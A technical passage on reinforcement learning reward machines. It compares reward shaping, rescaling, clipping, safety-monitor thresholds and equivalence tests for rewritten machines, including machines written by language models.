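Optimal-policy equivalence describes agents that have finished learning, but in practice training stops after a fixed number of steps, often before the agent reaches an optimal policy. Until then, the agent learns from individual rewards, which can differ a great deal between two equivalent machines. These differences can also matter when people add the machine's output to other rewards or use it for something other than training.

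### Training on shaped machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared three kinds of learner, with and without shaping, and computed the shaping potentials from the machine by value iteration. The basic learner runs on the product process. The second also learns from the imagined cases at other nodes. The third, a hierarchical learner, trains a small policy for each move between nodes, such as from u0 to u1, and a higher-level policy that chooses which of these to follow.

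| Domain | Runs | Basic learner | With imagined cases | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, four tasks | 60 | shaping helped | helped | hurt |
| Crafting grid, ten tasks | 10 maps, 6 trials each | helped | helped | did not help |
| Water world, ten tasks | 10 maps, 2 trials each | hurt | hurt | hurt |

In the two grids, the learners stored action values in a table. In the water world, an agent has to touch moving coloured balls in a given order. Positions and speeds there are real numbers, so the learners used neural networks to estimate action values. The paper shows the size of these effects in learning curves. Shaping added almost nothing to the computing time.

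The hierarchical learner can settle on a suboptimal policy however long it trains, because each small policy learns to reach its own target node quickly, regardless of what comes next. In the coffee task, it goes to the nearest coffee machine even when another one would make the whole trip shorter. We can therefore infer little about such a learner from a guarantee about optimal policies. Toro Icarte and colleagues found that shaping made it worse, though they weren't certain why, and with some settings the shaped version did slightly better.

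An older robotics experiment separates the effect of the rewards from the effect of knowing the machine's node. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, had a simulated robot arm stack one red block on another, guided by a camera image from above. They used γ = 0.7 and gave each node a potential of γ to the power of its distance from the goal. Two steps from the goal the potential is 0.49, so an action that changes nothing gives a reward of 0.7 · 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. The correct action gives 0. These are the highest values for picking and placing that two agents had learned, next to the true ones:

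| Situation | Action | True value | Shaping, node as input | Shaping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks on the table | pick (correct) | 0 | −0.021 | −0.073 |
| Both blocks on the table | place | −0.147 | −0.152 | −0.090 |
| One block in the gripper | pick | −0.210 | −0.355 | −0.150 |
| One block in the gripper | place (correct) | 0 | −0.061 | −0.112 |

Without the node as input, the gap between the right and the wrong action shrank from 0.147 to 0.017 in the first situation, and the robot sometimes tried to place a block it wasn't holding. The network could tell the two situations apart only by the number of red blocks left on the table. When the researchers used blocks of different sizes, shaping alone was enough.

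In a longer task, the robot had to put three coloured blocks into their bins. The agent given both the node and the shaping needed 2,000 batches of training to learn a good policy, while the one given only the shaping needed 10,000 to reach an acceptable success rate. An agent given only the node didn't learn the task. The paper doesn't report how many training runs these results are based on.

In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, the agent is also a neural network, and shaping helped. On the coffee task, with five sets of ten random maps, agents with and without shaping reached similar final performance, but the shaped agents reached it sooner and had slightly higher returns. The use of neural networks therefore can't by itself explain the poor results in the water world.

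### Shaping as a choice of starting values

For learners that use a table, there is an exact account of what shaping does. Q-learning begins with some starting value for every action and corrects it after each step:

new q = old q + α · [ reward + γ · (highest q at the next state) − old q ],

where α is the learning rate. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a note first published in 2003, compares two such learners. One receives shaped rewards. The other receives the original rewards, but its starting values are higher by the potential of each state.

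Suppose one learner trains on machine B with all values starting at 0, and another trains on A with values starting at 0.5 at u1 and 0 elsewhere. Both use α = 0.5. When they first enter corridor X and get coffee, the first learner's value for that action becomes 0.5 · 0.45 = 0.225. The second learner gets no reward, but the next state has a value of 0.5, so the second learner's value for the action becomes 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.225 too.

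The corrections stay equal from then on because the second learner's higher starting values add γΦ(next) − Φ(current) to the bracket, which is the shaping reward that the first learner receives. After the same experience, the two tables differ only by the potential, which is the same for every action at a given state. Most methods of choosing actions depend only on the differences between action values, so with these methods both learners choose their next action with the same probabilities.

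A good potential can speed up early learning, but a poor one can mislead the agent for a while. In E2, where corridor Z is optimal under both A and B, suppose the agent has tried each corridor once. Under B, with values starting at 0, X now has a value of 0.225 at the entrance. Z still has 0, because its coffee comes at step 5 and Q-learning passes value back only one step per run. An agent that explores at random 10% of the time will enter Z in about one run out of 20, and Z's value at the entrance doesn't change until the fifth visit. Under A, the agent isn't drawn to the wrong corridor, but the value at the entrance doesn't change until the ninth visit for Z or the tenth for X.

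Wiewiora warns that initial values below the true ones can make the search for a goal take exponentially long. In deterministic environments, initial values above the true ones keep this time polynomial, because the agent keeps trying actions it hasn't yet found to be worse than estimated.

This may explain the mixed results of Toro Icarte and colleagues. In the grids, they started every action value at 2. Their potentials for the coffee task are −0.9 at u0 and −1 at u1, so shaping had the same effect as starting at 1.1 and 1. These values are closer to the highest possible returns, 0.9 and 1, but not below them. A neural network typically starts with values around 0, so the same potentials would act like starting values near −1, which are far too low. Wiewiora's proof covers tables, not networks, so this is only a plausible reason for the trouble in the water world. *Automatic Reward Shaping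 from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for an exact match unrealistically strict, since both learners must see the same sequence of samples.

Even with a perfect potential, the wrong starting values can keep an agent from learning quickly. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal value of each cell in a 25 × 25 grid as its potential. The correct action then gives a reward of 0 and any other gives less. With starting values of 0, the agent quickly learned the way to the goal. With starting values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, the agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can tell which is correct. At −1, a wrong action that it happens to try early can look better than a correct one that it hasn't tried.

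Their remedy is to add a constant to all potentials except those at the end of an episode, which changes every reward except the last in an episode by the same amount. They tested it on Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley and receives −1 at every step. They trained a neural network ten times for each setting. Only two of the constants they tried led to policies that reliably solved the task. One left the rewards unchanged, and the other, which did better, raised each by 1.

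In a grid with the same reward of −1 per step, the matching constant worked in only some of the five runs. The potentials had become large and negative, so any step that ended an episode gave a large bonus. Some agents kept returning to a cell where the time limit had once ended an episode.

### Adding another reward

A reward machine often supplies only part of the reward. In one experiment by Toro Icarte and colleagues, a simulated running robot gets 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step for using large forces. Changing the 1,000 to 1 would leave the optimal policies for the lap reward alone the same, but the penalty could then outweigh the lap reward.

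The delivery task can show the same effect with numbers. Suppose the agent can either stand at the entrance indefinitely or enter corridor X, and each step it walks carries a penalty of 0.08. The walk takes ten steps, so with γ = 0.9 its total discounted penalty is 0.08 · (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 0.521. Standing still brings no penalty and no reward.

| Machine | Return for X without the cost | Return for X with the cost | Best choice with the cost |
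|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.387 | −0.134 | stand still |
| B | 0.387 | −0.134 | stand still |
| C | 0.644 | 0.123 | enter X |
| A with doubled rewards | 0.775 | 0.254 | enter X |

Without the cost, entering X at once is the only optimal choice under all four machines. With the cost, an agent trained on A stays at the entrance, while one trained on the doubled machine delivers the coffee. The two machines are universally policy-equivalent, so without the cost they have the same optimal policies in every building. Under A, the trip is worthwhile only if the cost per step is below about 0.059, and doubling the rewards doubles that limit. C also differs from A here, although the two matched before.

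If the same extra reward is added to A and B, they still have the same optimal policies, because their rewards still differ only by a shaping term. That term changes the return of every run by the same amount, −Φ(start node), whether the extra reward depends on the agent's position, its actions or the output of another machine. If both parts of a combined reward have been shaped, their potentials add. This assumes that the agent trains with the discount factor the shaping was built for.

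Adding a shaping term is the only rewrite that keeps the optimal policies the same whatever other reward is added to both the original and the rewritten machine. The added reward can turn the original machine's rewards into any others, so the rewrite has to preserve the optimal policies for every base reward, and only a shaping term does that.

The linear test for universal policy equivalence can check whether a rewrite is safe in this sense if the scale a is fixed at 1. B then passes against A, and the doubled machine fails because it needs a = 2. Shaping preserves the regularised policies of Shehab and colleagues, but a change of scale does not, because the entropy bonus in those policies is also an added reward.

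Exploration bonuses raise the same problem. Researchers often give an agent extra reward for reaching places where it can't yet predict what will happen. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites an agent that became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. A common remedy is to multiply the bonus by a factor and lower that factor until the bad behaviour stops. But a factor tuned for A makes the bonus only half as strong relative to the doubled machine's rewards, and a factor tuned for the doubled machine may be too high for A.

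Forbes and colleagues instead convert the bonus into a potential-based form, which preserves the optimal policies at any scale. In two small test environments, this kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training.

### Clipping, monitors and scores

Some training programs clip rewards, which means that they replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1. Clipping turns the doubled version of A back into A, which does no harm. Now multiply B's rewards by 4, which gives 1.8 for coffee, −0.2 for each further step at u1 and 2 for delivery. Clipping reduces the coffee and delivery rewards to 1 but leaves the penalty at −0.2. In E1, the returns are:

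| Corridor | Four times B | Four times B, clipped |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.550 | 0.362 |
| Y | 1.395 | 0.521 |

The agent now chooses Y, the slower corridor. The rewritten machine was equivalent to A in every environment, but the agent never received the machine's actual rewards.

A safety monitor may compare a learned value with a fixed threshold. In *RECREG*, an automaton assigns a cost of 1 if a forbidden sequence of events occurs. The cost isn't discounted, so its expected value is the probability of a violation. A backup policy learns to minimize this probability. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the program estimates the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk isn't below the threshold, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

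Suppose the threshold is 1%. Doubling the cost wouldn't change which backup policy is best, but an action with a true risk of 0.6% would have a value of 0.012, so the program would block it. Halving the cost would let through an action with a risk of 1.9%. Shaping can also let through actions whose true risk is above the threshold. If one node had a potential of 0.02 and every episode ended at potential zero, all values at that node would fall by 0.02. An action with a risk of 2.5% would then have a value of 0.005 and pass.

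People also use rewards to measure how well an agent is doing. Without discounting, every delivery earns 1 under A, while under B it earns 0.55 in X and 0.70 in Y. So on a chart of B's totals, an agent in E1 would appear to get worse as it learned to prefer X. A program set to stop training once the average total reaches 0.9 would stop under A but never under B.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* avoids this by leaving the shaping rewards out of the returns it reports. In the office grid, Toro Icarte and colleagues divide each score by that of an optimal policy, so 1 means optimal performance. In the water world, they divide by the score of the best run among all the learners, so 1 means only the best result in the experiment. For a rewritten machine, the simplest solution is to run the original alongside it during training. Both machines can take the same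 labels as input, so the agent can learn from the new rewards while the original rewards determine its score.

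## Which equivalence to require of a rewritten reward machine

The right equivalence to require depends on what the rewrite is for and on what might still change after someone approves it. Merging two duplicate nodes should leave every reward unchanged, while shaping changes rewards on purpose.

### How strong each notion is

The notions differ in what has to match, the rewards or only the optimal policies, and in where it has to match.

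| | In every environment | In one given environment |
|---|---|---|
| Same rewards | output equivalence | attainable output equivalence |
| Same optimal policies | universal policy equivalence | optimal-policy equivalence |

Each notion implies the one to its right, which requires the machines to agree in fewer environments. Each also implies the one below it, by the proof that equal rewards give equal optimal policies. Output equivalence means equal rewards in every environment, because every label sequence is possible in some environment. The two policy notions hold for a stated discount factor, and output equivalence implies them for all discount factors.

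None of these implications holds in reverse, as a comparison of five machines with A for γ = 0.9 shows:

| Machine | Output | Attainable output, E1 | Universal policy | Optimal policy, E1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with u1 doubled | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A, plus 1 for reaching the office without coffee | no | yes | no | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | no | yes |
| −A | no | no | no | no |

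Neither attainable output equivalence nor universal policy equivalence implies the other. B has the same optimal policies as A in every building but gives different rewards in E1. The machine that also rewards arriving without coffee gives the same rewards as A in E1 but has different optimal policies elsewhere. Two machines can satisfy both notions and still not be output equivalent. In a building without coffee, for example, A and B both give a reward of 0 at every step, but their outputs still differ on the label c.

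In some respects, C is closer to A than B is. In E1, C agrees with A for every γ between 0 and 1, whereas B agrees only up to about 0.924. If the building is final but someone may still tune the discount factor, C is the safer replacement.

The entropy-regularised notion in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* falls between the two notions in the right-hand column. Neither it nor universal policy equivalence implies the other, because under the entropy-regularised notion A with doubled rewards isn't equivalent to A, but in E1 the machine that rewards arriving without coffee is.

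### What each kind of rewrite needs

| Rewrite | Require | Hold fixed | Wrong verdict from another notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming or merging nodes | output equivalence | episode ends and success marks | optimal-policy equivalence in E1 would also accept C, which has different rewards |
| Dropping transitions thought impossible | attainable output equivalence | the set of possible label sequences | output equivalence and universal policy equivalence can reject a harmless deletion |
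| Adding intermediate rewards | universal policy equivalence with a = 1 | γ and episode ends | output equivalence rejects B, and optimal-policy equivalence in E1 accepts C |
| Rescaling all rewards | universal policy equivalence | other rewards: none, or scaled alike | output equivalence rejects A with doubled rewards |
| Changing the task | output equivalence on sequences the change shouldn't affect | the list of those sequences | optimal-policy equivalence accepts the change wherever the new rule makes no difference |

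Output equivalence compares only rewards, so it can merge nodes that mean different things. In the 2018 office task, minimisation would merge the node for a delivery with the node for a broken decoration because both give a reward of 0 forever, much as it merged success and the trap in the stacking task. Treating "the episode ended" and "the task succeeded" as extra outputs alongside the reward, then running the same pair search, keeps such nodes separate.

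In *ARM-FM*, each node has a description in ordinary language, and the agent receives a numerical encoding of that description as part of its input. Rewording a description therefore changes what the agent learns from, even though the rewards and the optimal behaviour stay the same.

**Dropping transitions.** The machine may read a sequence that the environment can't produce, because the labels come from a detector that can make mistakes. Suppose the detector wrongly reports the office on 1% of steps. In corridor Y, the agent walks four steps before it gets coffee, so the machine that rewards arriving without coffee would give that reward by mistake in about 4% of runs, while A would not.

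Parac and colleagues exploit this difference. They use a vision model to label camera images of a robot, and for the task "open both the drawer and the window", its labels for "window fully open" were right only 59% of the time. Their machines therefore include nodes for physical preconditions that the task never mentions, such as unlocking the drawer before opening it. With perfect labels, these nodes should make no difference to the rewards. With faulty labels, they prevent a false report of an open drawer from completing the task while the drawer is still locked. The robot succeeded in 98% of episodes with the extra nodes and a belief over the current node, compared with 59% with a plain machine that treated every label as correct. The extra nodes may explain only part of the gap, because the two agents also tracked the current node differently.

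**Rescaling** must change all rewards by the same factor. In *ARM-FM*, some generated machines led a robot arm to grasp an object and then not move it, and a person fixed this by scaling the rewards for specific events. That may be a good correction, but it changes the intermediate rewards, so it needs the test for those. Similarly, cutting C's coffee reward from 0.45 to 0.05 and leaving the delivery reward alone would restore the right choice in E2. The agent could still choose wrongly in other buildings, because without the charge for carrying coffee, the linear test accepts only a coffee reward of 0.

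**Changing the task.** Sometimes the new machine is supposed to differ from the old one. For one task with a locked door, the first machine in *ARM-FM* had no transition for an agent that picks up the key and then drops it. A person pointed this out, and the model added the transition. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds restrictions that a user requests, such as not bumping into plants. Its language model turns each restriction into new propositions, and the reward machine penalizes each violation.

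Full equivalence is the wrong requirement for such edits, but the reviewer can still check that nothing else changed by running the two machines alongside a small automaton that accepts exactly the sequences without the new event. This limits the pair search to sequences in which nobody drops a key or bumps into a plant, and the two machines should give identical rewards on all of them. An unrestricted search should then find a counterexample that contains the new event. If it finds none, the edit had no effect.

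### Strict or tolerant

One reason to require output equivalence is that the engineer can check it without knowing the building, the discount factor or what other rewards the agent will receive. Another is that the agent gets the same rewards at the same steps, so clipping, exploration bonuses and score thresholds work as before. When the check fails, it returns a short counterexample that a person can read and judge. For two three-node machines, the counterexample has at most five labels.

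Exact equality also holds across a long series of edits. If a language model revises a machine fifty times and each version is output-equivalent to the last, the fiftieth is output-equivalent to the original. With a tolerance of 0.001 per edit, fifty edits can change a reward by 0.05, which is the whole difference between B and C.

One objection to requiring output equivalence is that it rejects the edits people most want to make. The Minecraft-like task in *ARM-FM* gives a reward only for obtaining a diamond, and the agent has to gather wood, stone and iron first. An agent trained on that reward alone made almost no progress, while one that also received the generated machine's intermediate rewards consistently completed the whole sequence. An output equivalence check would have blocked this improvement because it forbids adding intermediate rewards. Equal rewards also don't guarantee equal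 training, since an agent that learns separate values for u1a and u1b needs more experience than one with a single u1.

The argument for tolerating different rewards is that rewards exist to select behaviour. Doubling the rewards in A should leave the agent's behaviour the same in every building, so rejecting the doubled machine is a bit like rejecting a change of units. B changes more than that, but for γ = 0.9 every policy falls short of the best policy by exactly the same amount as under A.

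However, the equivalence of A and B depends on facts that are usually specified outside the machines. The discount factor is a training setting, and the time limit is part of the environment's code. Raising γ to 0.99 makes the slower corridor in E1 optimal under B, even though B itself hasn't changed. This is a serious objection if nobody records the assumptions. If they are recorded, a program can repeat the linear test with very little computation whenever γ or the rules for ending an episode change. Recording and retesting works less well for equivalence in one environment, because buildings change without anyone editing a file.

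Universal policy equivalence with a = 1 therefore seems the best default for edits that add or move rewards. It permits shaping, holds in every building and still holds when someone adds the same reward to both machines. Edits that aren't meant to change the rewards should pass the stricter output test. Equivalence in one environment is enough only if the agent will never work anywhere else.

### A check in stages

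Before running the three tests, the engineer fills in any missing arrows and writes down γ, the nodes where episodes can end, any other rewards, and any label sequences that cannot occur. If the machine passes one test under these assumptions, the engineer can skip the later ones.

1. **Test the outputs.** Run the pair search. If it succeeds, record the list of matched node pairs, which anyone can check arrow by arrow. If it fails, record the shortest counterexample. If the engineer has ruled out some label sequences, repeat the search without them, and add that restriction to the assumptions of any pass.
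2. **Test for scale and shaping.** Solve the linear equations, with a = 1 if the agent receives other rewards. If there is a solution, record a, the potentials and γ, and confirm that every node where an episode can end has potential zero. If there is none, record the equations that contradict each other, and preferably two label sequences that the machines rank differently.
3. **Test the given environment.** Solve the joint product. If the optimal actions agree everywhere, record the values under both machines, the environment's transition probabilities and γ. If they disagree, record a joint state where they do, the best actions there and the return the agent would lose under the original machine.

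A failure in the first or second stage isn't a final rejection. It means that any later pass will hold under narrower conditions. For A, B and C, the records look like this:

| Stage | A to B | A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | fails on c: A pays 0, B pays 0.45 | fails on c: A pays 0, C pays 0.45 |
| Linear test, γ = 0.9 | passes with a = 1, Φ(u1) = 0.5 and other potentials 0 | fails: coffee requires Φ(u1) = 0.5, but the loop at u1 requires 0 |
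| E1 | not needed | passes: enter X under both |
| E2 | not needed | fails at the entrance: Z under A, X under C |
| Approved use | any building, if γ = 0.9 and no episode ends at u1 | E1 only |

The first stage gives the same counterexample for both rewrites, so the engineer can't use it to learn that B is sound and C isn't, but the second stage does distinguish them. For C, the contradiction is easy to see from two sequences, one with coffee at the first step and nothing afterwards, and one with nothing at all. A gives 0 for both, so it ranks them equally. C gives 0.45 for the first, so it rewards the agent for fetching coffee that nobody receives.

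An engineer who skipped the second stage and tested C only in E1 would have approved it. Testing in more buildings wouldn't necessarily help, because the quicker corridor has the higher return under both A and C whenever it also has coffee at least as early. C would pass in a hundred such buildings, and the agent would still be late in E2 and would never deliver in the building where the early coffee leads to no office.

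### Machines written by language models

Most research on language models in this area has them write a reward machine from a description. A formal comparison then needs a reference machine that an expert has written separately. When a model rewrites an existing machine, the original serves as the reference, so an expert doesn't need to write one.

Parac and colleagues had such references for twelve tasks and asked an open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, to write each machine ten times. They counted a generated machine as equivalent if it had the same minimal accepting label sequences as the reference, up to a length of 15. A sequence is accepting if it takes the machine to its success node. With propositions from the experts, all 120 machines were equivalent. When the model also generated the propositions, 114 of the 120 were equivalent, and the other six were malformed, for example because one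 label led to two different nodes.

These results depended on asking the model for one small machine per independent sub-goal and combining them afterwards. When the model had to write the whole machine at once, it failed all ten times on each of three robot tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as opening a drawer and a window. Success in training might not reveal such an error, because a machine that accepted only "drawer, then window" would still teach the robot to open both.

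The test checks whether two machines accept the same label sequences and ignores their rewards. If u2 is the success node, machines A, B and C accept the same sequences, and so does −A, which gives a negative reward for every delivery. But the test can distinguish success from failure when both nodes give reward 0, which output equivalence cannot do. Checking every sequence of up to 15 labels is enough only if the two machines have at most 16 nodes between them, by the bound on shortest counterexamples. The policies in the paper's experiments came from the expert-written machines, so the paper's success rates aren't evidence about the generated machines.

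When the generated and expert propositions had different names, the same language model wrote each generated proposition as a formula over the expert propositions. A mistake in this translation could make the test compare the wrong events. A rewrite that keeps the original labels avoids this problem.

Researchers who have models write temporal logic formulas often use an exact test. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) count a formula as correct only if the same sequences satisfy it and the reference formula. Both check this with Spot, a software library for temporal logic and automata. For tasks that finish after finitely many steps, a program could turn each formula into a machine that gives a reward of 1 at the step where the formula becomes certain to hold. Equivalent formulas would then produce output-equivalent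 machines. But formulas contain no intermediate rewards, so cases like B and C don't arise in this test.

Such tests find many errors that a format check would miss. *LTLGuard* (2026) raised the share of well-formed formulas produced by Mistral-7B, a small model, from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% of the formulas in that configuration were logically equivalent to the expected ones. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems without any examples. In one case it misread "unless" as a plain negation.

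*Beyond Memorization* (2026) tests automata written by language models on all strings up to a fixed length and on random longer ones, and records every counterexample. According to the paper, no finite set of tests can settle equivalence by itself. But the references it tests against are regular expressions, so a program can convert them into automata and run the pair search to get a definite answer.

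When researchers can't make a formal comparison, they ask another model to judge. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) translates sentences into formulas about what groups of agents can bring about. A predicted formula may use different names from the reference formula, and there is no shared model of the environment in which to compare the two, so a language model judges any prediction that doesn't match exactly. The researchers chose the judge that agreed best with people and excluded it from the systems they tested. *ARM-FM* also used a judge, to evaluate reward machines that various models had written for 1,000 grid-world tasks without human correction, and larger models did better. A judge's approval doesn't establish any of the equivalences, and it comes with no certificate that someone else could check.

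Training results are even weaker evidence. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, the model revises its previous reward code using the success rate, the average reward and a list of diagnosed problems. On one example task with a key and a door, the success rate rose from 29% to 99% for a single random seed. One of the changes was a bonus for getting further along the x-axis than before, which helps only if the goal lies in that direction. This loop selects rewards that work in the training environment, whether or not they would also work elsewhere.

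*ARM-FM* sketches a proof that its machines preserve the optimal policy of the original task, which rewards the agent only at the goal. The proof requires that the rewards around any cycle of nodes add up to zero or less, and that the final reward exceed anything the agent can collect without finishing.

C meets both conditions. Its loops all give a reward of 0, and its reward of 0.5 for the delivery is more than the 0.45 for the coffee. Yet for γ = 0.9, the optimal policy under C takes the slower corridor in E2. The conditions add up rewards without discounting, so they don't account for the advantage of collecting a bonus early. During training, the agent in *ARM-FM* receives the original reward as well as the machine's, but the claim still fails. With A's reward added to C's, X is worth 1.031 in E2 and Z is worth 0.941.

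One of the paper's machines gives a reward of 0.1 for picking up a key and −0.1 for losing it, and the paper calls this structure potential-based. This is correct without discounting, but for γ below 1, the machine would also have to give a small negative reward on every step on which the agent holds the key, as B does for coffee. The error may rarely matter with rewards this small, but the linear test would detect it before training.

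Here is how B, C and −A would do as replacements for A under the checks that don't rely on a judge:

| Check | B | C | −A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same accepted sequences | pass | pass | pass |
| Conditions on cycles and final reward | pass | pass | fail |
| Trained agent delivers in E2 | pass | pass | pass |
| Output equivalence | fail | fail | fail |
| Linear test, γ = 0.9 | pass | fail | fail |

Even −A passes the training check, because the corridors of E2 leave the agent no way to avoid the office. Only the linear test accepts B and rejects C. *ARM-FM* leaves formal verification of its machines to future work, and none of these papers tests whether two machines have the same optimal policies.
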